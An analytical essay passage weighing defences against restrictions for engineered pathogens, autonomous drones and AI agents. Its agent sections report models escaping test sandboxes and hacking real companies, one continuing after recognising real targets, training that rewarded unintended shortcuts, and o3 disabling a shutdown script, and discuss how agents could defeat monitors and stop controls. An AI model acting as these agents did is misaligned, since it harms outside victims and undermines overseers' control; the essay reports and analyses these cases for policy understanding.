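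The team worked only on computers and made none of the harmful proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been dangerous. But reporting and fixing the weakness went much better than the reporting of software flaws to volunteers. The researchers found the weakness before any known attacker used it, and only a few developers had to write the fix. The researchers also restricted access to the most sensitive data, much as Anthropic and OpenAI later did with their cryptographic findings.

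### Why screening depends on regulation

A repaired screening program does nothing at a supplier that doesn't use it. Suppose suppliers with 80% of the market screen orders and catch 97% of the dangerous ones. If attackers chose suppliers at random, in proportion to their sales, screening would stop about 78% of their orders. But attackers can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, and screening stops none of the orders they place there. Partial adoption is less of a problem for HTTPS, because each website that adopts it protects its own visitors whatever other sites do.

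A careful supplier also has to pay for software and expert staff, and may lose customers to a cheaper competitor. This helps explain why companies would want a law that binds everyone. Hopkins (2026) finds in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that mandatory screening has support in the industry and in both American parties, though gridlock in Congress has been an obstacle.

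The United States still promotes DNA screening mainly through its research funding. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen, starting in spring 2025. President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025. Newsroom America's listing for 23 November 2026 includes a report by the think tank CSIS on a new screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy covers federally funded science, and urges Congress to extend screening to everyone else. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would do so.

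Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers to screen. The European Parliament and the member governments must approve the proposal before it becomes law.

Hopkins suggests that even if only the United States made screening a condition of selling there, foreign suppliers might adopt it for all their customers. The export controls of the 1990s spread weak encryption in a similar way. A mandate would also have to cover benchtop machines that let laboratories make DNA without ordering it from a supplier.

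DNA screening is therefore both a defensive tool and a restriction. It keeps dangerous DNA from people with no good reason to have it, which reduces the harm that AI advice can do, no matter who has the AI. But it does not stop someone who obtains a pathogen from nature or steals it from a laboratory.

### Finding an outbreak in sewage

Infected people shed genetic material from many pathogens into sewage, often before they see a doctor. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, although no patient in the country had reported paralysis. The health service then offered children in the city an extra dose of vaccine.

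That test looked for a particular virus. Metagenomic monitoring instead reads a sample of all the genetic material in the sewage, and software looks for sequences that resemble a threat, show signs of engineering, or are rapidly becoming more common. It could in principle detect a pathogen that nobody had thought to look for. But most of the material comes from harmless bacteria, so a laboratory may have to read billions of fragments to find a few from a new virus. Pilot programmes have detected common viruses this way, but none has yet faced an engineered virus that it needed to detect early.

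The value of an earlier warning is easier to estimate. If infections double every three days, they grow about tenfold in ten days, so a warning ten days earlier means about a tenth as many people are infected when the response begins. Monitoring protects people only if a response follows, and building a monitoring network takes months or years because each city needs sampling sites, laboratory capacity and officials who will act on an ambiguous signal.

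### Masks and clean air

A good respirator filters at least 95% of test particles and works against any airborne pathogen. Reusable models can be stored for years, so a government that had bought enough could protect essential workers within days. American officials admitted in March 2020 that the national stockpile held only about 1% of the masks that a severe pandemic would require.

People also have to wear respirators for them to work. In a trial of about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh during the covid pandemic, a campaign raised mask use from 13% to 42% and reduced symptomatic infections by about 9%. Most of the masks were less protective than respirators, so the result understates what good equipment could do, but it shows that a filter's effect on a population can differ from its laboratory rating.

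Filtration and germicidal ultraviolet light require less of individuals. Filters remove particles from the air, while ultraviolet light damages the genetic material or proteins of microbes so that they can't infect anyone. Older lamps can hurt people's skin and eyes, so installers direct the light above head height. Newer lamps produce far-UVC, a shorter wavelength that hardly penetrates living skin, so they can shine on an occupied room.

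The standard Wells-Riley model gives an idea of the benefit. It assumes that air mixes evenly, and puts each person's chance of infection at

P = 1 − e^(−d/Q)

where Q is the supply of clean air and d depends on the number of infectious people, how much virus they release, how fast others breathe and how long they all stay. Suppose that 30% of people in a room would become infected with two changes of air an hour. Six changes would reduce this to 11%, and twelve to 6%. The model leaves out infection at close range, where someone can inhale another person's breath before it reaches a filter or lamp.

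British and American researchers found in 2022 that far-UVC lamps cut the concentration of airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98%. Results in real buildings have been weaker. A 2025 trial of germicidal lamps in four Australian care homes found no clear reduction in respiratory infections on its main measure, although a secondary analysis suggested a fall of about 12%. The lamps were only in shared areas, so residents could infect one another elsewhere. Far-UVC also generates small amounts of ozone, so buildings still need ventilation.

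### How fast a vaccine can arrive

An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells temporary instructions for making a harmless piece of a pathogen, which trains the immune system to recognise it. Manufacturers can make vaccines for different diseases with much the same process, changing only the instructions. Moderna settled on a covid vaccine design within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020. Testing and manufacturing took much longer. Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested covid vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, 326 days after scientists released the sequence.

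Several governments and the vaccine coalition CEPI want to cut that time to 100 days. They would prepare prototype vaccines for each major family of viruses and keep factories and trial sites ready. This might not work for every pathogen. Researchers already understood coronaviruses fairly well in 2020, whereas four decades of work have produced no vaccine against HIV. Political support can also disappear. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA projects worth almost $500 million.

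Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late to contain a fast outbreak alone. If cases doubled every three days without limit, one infection would become more infections than there are people in the world in that time, but only about 140 if other measures stretched the doubling time to two weeks. Respirators and clean air are therefore especially valuable before anyone has a vaccine.

### Why clean air can't spread like HTTPS

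A browser update can reach billions of devices in days, but cleaning indoor air would require millions of landlords, schools and employers to buy and maintain equipment. Much of the benefit would go to visitors and to people those visitors would otherwise infect. Website owners faced a milder version of this problem until Let's Encrypt made HTTPS certificates free, but every air filter costs money to make.

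| Defence | Does it need to know the pathogen? | Who has to act | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Mostly | Every supplier | Months for a software repair, years for a law |
| Sewage monitoring | No, if metagenomic | Cities and laboratories | Months to years to build |
| Respirators | No | Governments, then users | Days from a stockpile, months or more without one |
| Clean air | No | Building owners | Years |
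| Vaccines | Usually | Drug companies, regulators and health services | 326 days in 2020, with a goal of 100 |

Building codes are the nearest equivalent to a browser's default settings, because they can require cleaner air without each occupant having to choose it. But they apply mainly to new buildings and major renovations, and most people live and work in older buildings. Public money could speed up improvements in schools and hospitals. Both approaches require more government action than web encryption did.

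Physical defences can end an outbreak without stopping every infection, an advantage that is easy to miss when they are compared with encryption. An outbreak shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose this number starts at three, and clean air reduces transmission by 40%, masks by another 40%, and testing and isolation by 30%. If the effects are independent, the number falls to 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.76. None of these measures could end the outbreak alone. For a virus as contagious as measles, starting at about 15, the same measures would leave the number at almost four, and the outbreak would keep growing.

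### Can defence replace restriction in biology?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that governments can already guard the later steps of a biological attack without controlling AI development. They suggest screening DNA orders better, tracking access to dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps with the help of AI. These measures would also work against an attacker who had never used AI. The laboratory trials give the argument some support, since physical work was still a serious obstacle for novices in 2025.

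One counterargument is that attack may stay easier than mass protection. An attacker can choose the pathogen, place and time, and needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to equip whole populations without knowing what is coming. As Hendrycks and colleagues note, a pathogen copies itself. The attacker's effort therefore doesn't have to grow with the number of victims, whereas a vaccine programme has to reach people one by one.

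This reply is strongest against plans that wait for an outbreak. It is weaker against defences that are already in place and work on any airborne pathogen, since the attacker can't avoid them by choosing a different virus. In principle, a society with clean air in most buildings, stored respirators and prototype vaccines could survive attacks that would devastate an unprepared one. But no country has put all three in place, and no trial has shown that together they would contain a highly contagious engineered virus. An attack could also spread by a route that masks and filters don't block.

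Biology fails one of the six conditions for replacing a prohibition, the ability to survive a single failure, and only some of its defences block a whole class of attack. The case for keeping narrow restrictions on DNA and dangerous pathogens is therefore strong, even for people who would leave most AI models open. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines prevention with detection, attribution of attacks, response and resilience. A state might give up on an attack if it expected the attack to fail and investigators could trace it, but a person who wanted to cause harm whatever the consequences might try anyway.

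Restrictions on AI could still give society time to build these defences, but perhaps not enough. Toner thought that the adaptation buffer for AI that helps novices create known pathogens had already begun when she proposed the idea, and she doubted that society would cope if several such threats arrived within a few years. Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months. In that time, a government could stockpile respirators or make more suppliers screen their orders, but it could not replace the ventilation in a country's schools.

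## Autonomous weapons and autonomous AI agents

Armies in Ukraine have changed their defences against drones within weeks, far faster than any country could refit its schools against airborne disease. The war is a good test of defence against autonomous weapons, which do part of their work without a person, such as steering into a target. It is a much weaker test of defence against AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. Soldiers decide to launch a drone and benefit if it hits, whereas an agent can do things that nobody wanted, not even the company that runs it.

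### How jamming pushed drones towards onboard guidance

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view drones, which cost around $500. The pilot watches video from the drone through goggles and steers it into a target by radio. A jammer drowns the radio signal in noise, so the pilot loses the picture or the controls. In May 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones of all kinds a month, and they considered Russian jamming a major cause. Early in 2025 they estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. An army can afford many such failures because the drones are cheap, and small drones still accounted for 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed.

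One of the two main ways drone makers found around jamming was to replace the radio with an optical fibre that unspools behind the drone. Russia began using fibre drones in 2024, and a year later both armies had them in large numbers. Jammers have no effect on them, but the fibre limits their range and can snag or break.

The other is onboard guidance. The pilot flies the drone near a target and selects it on the screen. A small computer on the drone then tracks the target from frame to frame and steers towards it, so jamming over the last few hundred metres has no effect. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Those numbers may be optimistic, since the people best placed to supply them are the drones' builders.

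Even a smaller improvement would pay for itself. At a 15% hit rate, an army uses nearly seven $500 drones per hit, which costs about $3,300. If guidance adds $200 to the cost of each drone and raises the hit rate to 75%, a hit costs about $930.

UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A drone whose pilot has picked the target doesn't meet that definition, but enabling it to pick its own targets is mostly a matter of software. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that Russia was using a drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. Because jamming cuts drones off from their pilots, it gave both armies a reason to build the kind of weapon that many governments want to restrict. Few defences examined so far have had that effect. Encrypting the web pushed spies towards hacking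 phones, but the hacking was no more dangerous to the public than the surveillance it replaced.

### What it costs to stop a drone

Russia's long-range Shahed drones, originally an Iranian design, fly hundreds of kilometres to hit cities and power stations. Estimates of their price range from about $20,000 to $50,000. The table uses $35,000 per drone and approximate public prices for the weapons that can shoot them down.

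| Interceptor | Price per shot | Compared with the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 missile | $4 million | 114 times as much |
| Sidewinder air-to-air missile | $450,000 | 13 times as much |
| Laser-guided rocket | $30,000 | Slightly less |
| Interceptor drone | $3,000 | Less than a tenth |

The average cost of an interception is the price of a shot divided by its chance of success. If a $3,000 interceptor drone succeeds one time in three, each interception costs $9,000, which is still about a quarter of the price of a Shahed. These figures leave out radar, launchers and crews.

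The price of an interceptor should be compared with the damage it prevents as well as the price of the drone. A $4 million missile is worth firing if it saves a power station that would cost $100 million to repair. Supply is the more serious problem. Lockheed Martin made about 500 PAC-3 missiles of the latest type in 2024, while Ukraine's air force counted more than 6,000 long-range drones and decoys in July 2025 alone. Only the cheap interceptors can match those numbers. Even then, a defence that stops 90% of 6,000 drones lets 600 through. Hits also increase with the size of the attack in Garfinkel and Dafoe's missile example.

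These successes have tended to be short-lived. In March 2024 Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told a congressional subcommittee that the American Excalibur artillery shell, which relies on satellite navigation, hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, Russian jamming had reduced this to 6%. Soldiers have since hung nets over roads to catch fibre drones, and Russia has added jet engines to some of its long-range drones, which makes them harder to intercept.

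Some newer defences work regardless of how a drone navigates. Britain's DragonFire laser costs about £10 a shot, according to the defence ministry, though cloud and rain weaken the beam. High-power microwaves disrupt a drone's electronics, whether a pilot or a computer is steering. In August 2025 the American company Epirus said that its microwave weapon had disabled 49 drones at once in a demonstration. These weapons come closest to blocking a whole class of attack, but a test-range demonstration gives little indication of how many a country could afford to put around its cities.

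Defences have also spread slowly beyond the armies that need them every day. When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, NATO sent fighter jets, which shot some down with missiles that cost far more than the drones, although Ukraine had been working on cheaper methods for three years. Civilians near the front have even less protection. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had killed almost 150 civilians around Kherson, and concluded that the attacks were crimes against humanity. People were steering those drones and the attacks were already illegal, so a rule requiring human control would not by itself have prevented them.

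### Talks without a treaty

On 21 November 2026 a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attributes it to Russia. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons and raised procedural objections.

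The conference instead told a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. According to Jurist, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

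There was no prohibition on autonomous weapons for defence to replace. Ukraine and Russia built jammers and interceptors because drones were attacking them. Better jammers would not settle the argument in Geneva, which is partly about who is responsible for a killing when no person chose the victim.

The failure also doesn't show that bans on weapons are hopeless. In 1995 members of the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Campaigners who couldn't get a complete ban on anti-personnel mines through the convention helped create a separate treaty in 1997, which most of the world's countries have joined. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving it because of the threat from Russia. Autonomous drones resemble mines more than blinding lasers, because armies under attack find them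 useful. They are also harder to inspect than either, because a software update could let a piloted drone choose its own targets.

### AI agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes the technical report that followed. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and reached accounts at other companies. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

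OpenAI had missed several warnings. An internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. After that alarm, the staff on duty decided the test could continue.

The agents were trying to complete hacking tests, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results in unintended ways when their proper tools failed, which may have encouraged the behaviour.

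Anthropic then searched its own records and found that six of 141,006 test runs had led to unauthorised access to three organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That is about one run in 23,500, but a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests can expect rare failures. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, the models could reach the internet, and they attacked real systems that they mistook for part of the exercise.

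The three models behaved differently when they found signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may respond better, though three unplanned cases can't establish a trend.

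Anthropic's follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the original search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

The company also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developer intends). eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the company later also named two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later explanation fits the evidence better, because a wrong setting explains how the models reached the internet but not why Opus 4.7 continued after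 recognising a real company.

Meta has said one of its models hacked real systems during testing. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online after researchers deliberately gave it internet access, though they found no resulting harm. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports an allegation that thousands of OpenAI agents ignored instructions and took control of a German website in May.

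None of this was an AI takeover, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. The testers also asked the models to hack and left off the safeguards that protect the public versions, so the results overstate how often ordinary agents would behave this way. But the known cases are only those that somebody looked for and chose to disclose.

The law has lagged behind AI agents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October inquiry by the EU's AI Office and notes that lawyers contested the reach of the EU's AI Act. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped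 during testing. The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument fails, the law will apply least to the stage at which the agents escaped.

### Guarding against agents from outside

People who want protection that doesn't depend on AI companies being careful usually propose hardened infrastructure, verified identity for agents, monitoring by cloud providers, and a reliable way to stop a system mid-task. The summer's incidents give some evidence about each of these defences.

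Hardened infrastructure would have helped with Anthropic's incidents, since its models got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. It would have helped less with OpenAI's, because those agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Slow patching exposes hospitals and utilities to AI agents as well as to criminals.

Detecting an intruder is a separate problem, which Hugging Face handled fairly well. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model that sorts security alerts helped to spot the attack. But neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. In one incident, a Claude model put harmful software on a public registry. The registry's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it.

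Restrictions on AI also hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack. SC Media reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 separate actions, far too many for a small team to read quickly. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company asked leading commercial models for help, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own equipment before an attack. A universal ban on such models would have left Hugging Face worse off.

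Verified identity would link an AI agent visiting a website to the agent's owner. The agent would sign each request with a private key from its owner. The website would check the signature, much as a browser checks a certificate, and allow only the actions the owner had authorised. If the agent misbehaved, the owner could cancel its key. Cloudflare and others have been developing such a standard for automated visitors to websites. After the Anthropic incidents, security experts called for stronger operational controls and identity measures, as Simmons (2026) reported in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*.

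This works well for agents that follow the rules. It is less useful against an agent that steals a person's login, as the agents in several of these incidents did, because the website can't distinguish the agent from the account's owner. Sites could refuse every visitor without a verified identity, but that would end anonymous use of the internet for people too.

Cloud providers can notice signs of runaway agents that a single website can't. A large group of agents needs many chips, so a customer's use may suddenly jump, or the customer's machines may begin to probe thousands of addresses. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report the training of large models that could aid hackers. Monitoring for runaway agents would have to cover models in use as well as in training, and it would still miss small models on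 private machines. Providers also can't assume that the person paying for an account is the one using it, since OpenAI's agents got into a system belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company.

A stop control helps only if someone uses it and the agent can't interfere. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June, but they misjudged the alarm. The research group Palisade tested for interference in 2025 by telling several models that a script was about to shut down their computer. OpenAI's o3 disabled the script in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 without that instruction. A control outside the agent's reach is safer, such as a cloud provider's ability to cut power to the machine, but it works only if the agent hasn't already copied itself somewhere else.

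### Why an agent is harder to defend against than a fixed ability

Several imperfect defences can combine into a good one. Suppose an agent has to get past three barriers, each of which fails to stop one attempt in ten. If the barriers fail independently, one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. Over a thousand attempts, though, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

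This illustration is too pessimistic in that a failed attempt can raise an alarm, so defenders who respond quickly would never allow a thousand. It is too optimistic in that the attempts aren't really independent. A capable agent can learn from each failure and look for weaknesses the barriers share. Three monitors built on similar models, for example, might all miss the same thing. The 1918 virus can't search for weaknesses in a building's air filters. Engineers do redesign drones to counter jammers, but that takes weeks. An agent that meets an obstacle can try something else in the same run, as the Claude models did when they couldn't reach their intended targets.

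Defenders can also automate their responses, and most of today's agents leave plenty of traces. If AI abilities grow gradually and many defensive systems of similar strength are in use, it is reasonable to hope that outside defences will contain the occasional runaway agent. That hope is much weaker if one system becomes far more capable than all the systems defending against it.

Toner leaves this danger out of her argument for adaptation, partly because societies have long dealt with bad actors using new tools but have never dealt with machines more capable than humans. Her distinction between fixed and frontier targets also leaves room for some restrictions. She considers chip export controls useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands.

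The adaptation buffer also begins too late to protect against uncontrolled agents, which are dangerous inside the company that made them before anyone outside knows what they can do. Hugging Face had no buffer against a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The case for restriction is therefore stronger here than it is for hackers with open-weight models, because restrictions apply where the danger begins and affect only a few developers.

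### Proposals to ban or cap advanced AI

The broadest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The kind of international halt Barnett and Scher favour would go further, and Buterin's soft pause would be temporary.

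Critics say the bill is too broad. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that it would cover systems already in use. The objection is serious because the skills that make an agent dangerous also help defenders, and banning them could take away tools like those that fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox. An American ban would also leave Chinese developers free to continue unless their government agreed to something similar.

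The same article reports that Casar has since made a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would forbid recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This is closer to the danger that worries people most, but legislators would struggle to define what is banned. AI already writes much of the code at leading companies, and it is hard to say when a tool that helps researchers becomes a system that improves itself. Inspectors would also need access to the companies, because all of this work can be done internally.

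OpenAI's leaders want limits that move. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), in The Next Web, reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gave probability *pᵢ* to each of the *N* tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

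exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Measuring it takes little computation, and it usually falls as developers train larger models on more text, so it could serve as a warning of a big jump in ability.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published the company's own figures and offered to work together. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Such training can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its text prediction, so a company could stay under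 the cap while its agents became far better at hacking. OpenAI's agents also received rewards for using unintended routes during this kind of training, so a cap on perplexity alone might encourage the behaviour that led to the summer's incidents.

A better standard would combine several measures, including how long a task an agent can complete and how it behaves when a test goes wrong. The agreement would still have to cover companies that have more to gain by staying out, and competitors who agree to hold back their products may need protection from antitrust law. Someone would also have to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard. From January to July, Anthropic and its testing partner did not know that some of their test machines could reach the internet, which is a good reason to have outsiders check the safeguards as well as the test scores.
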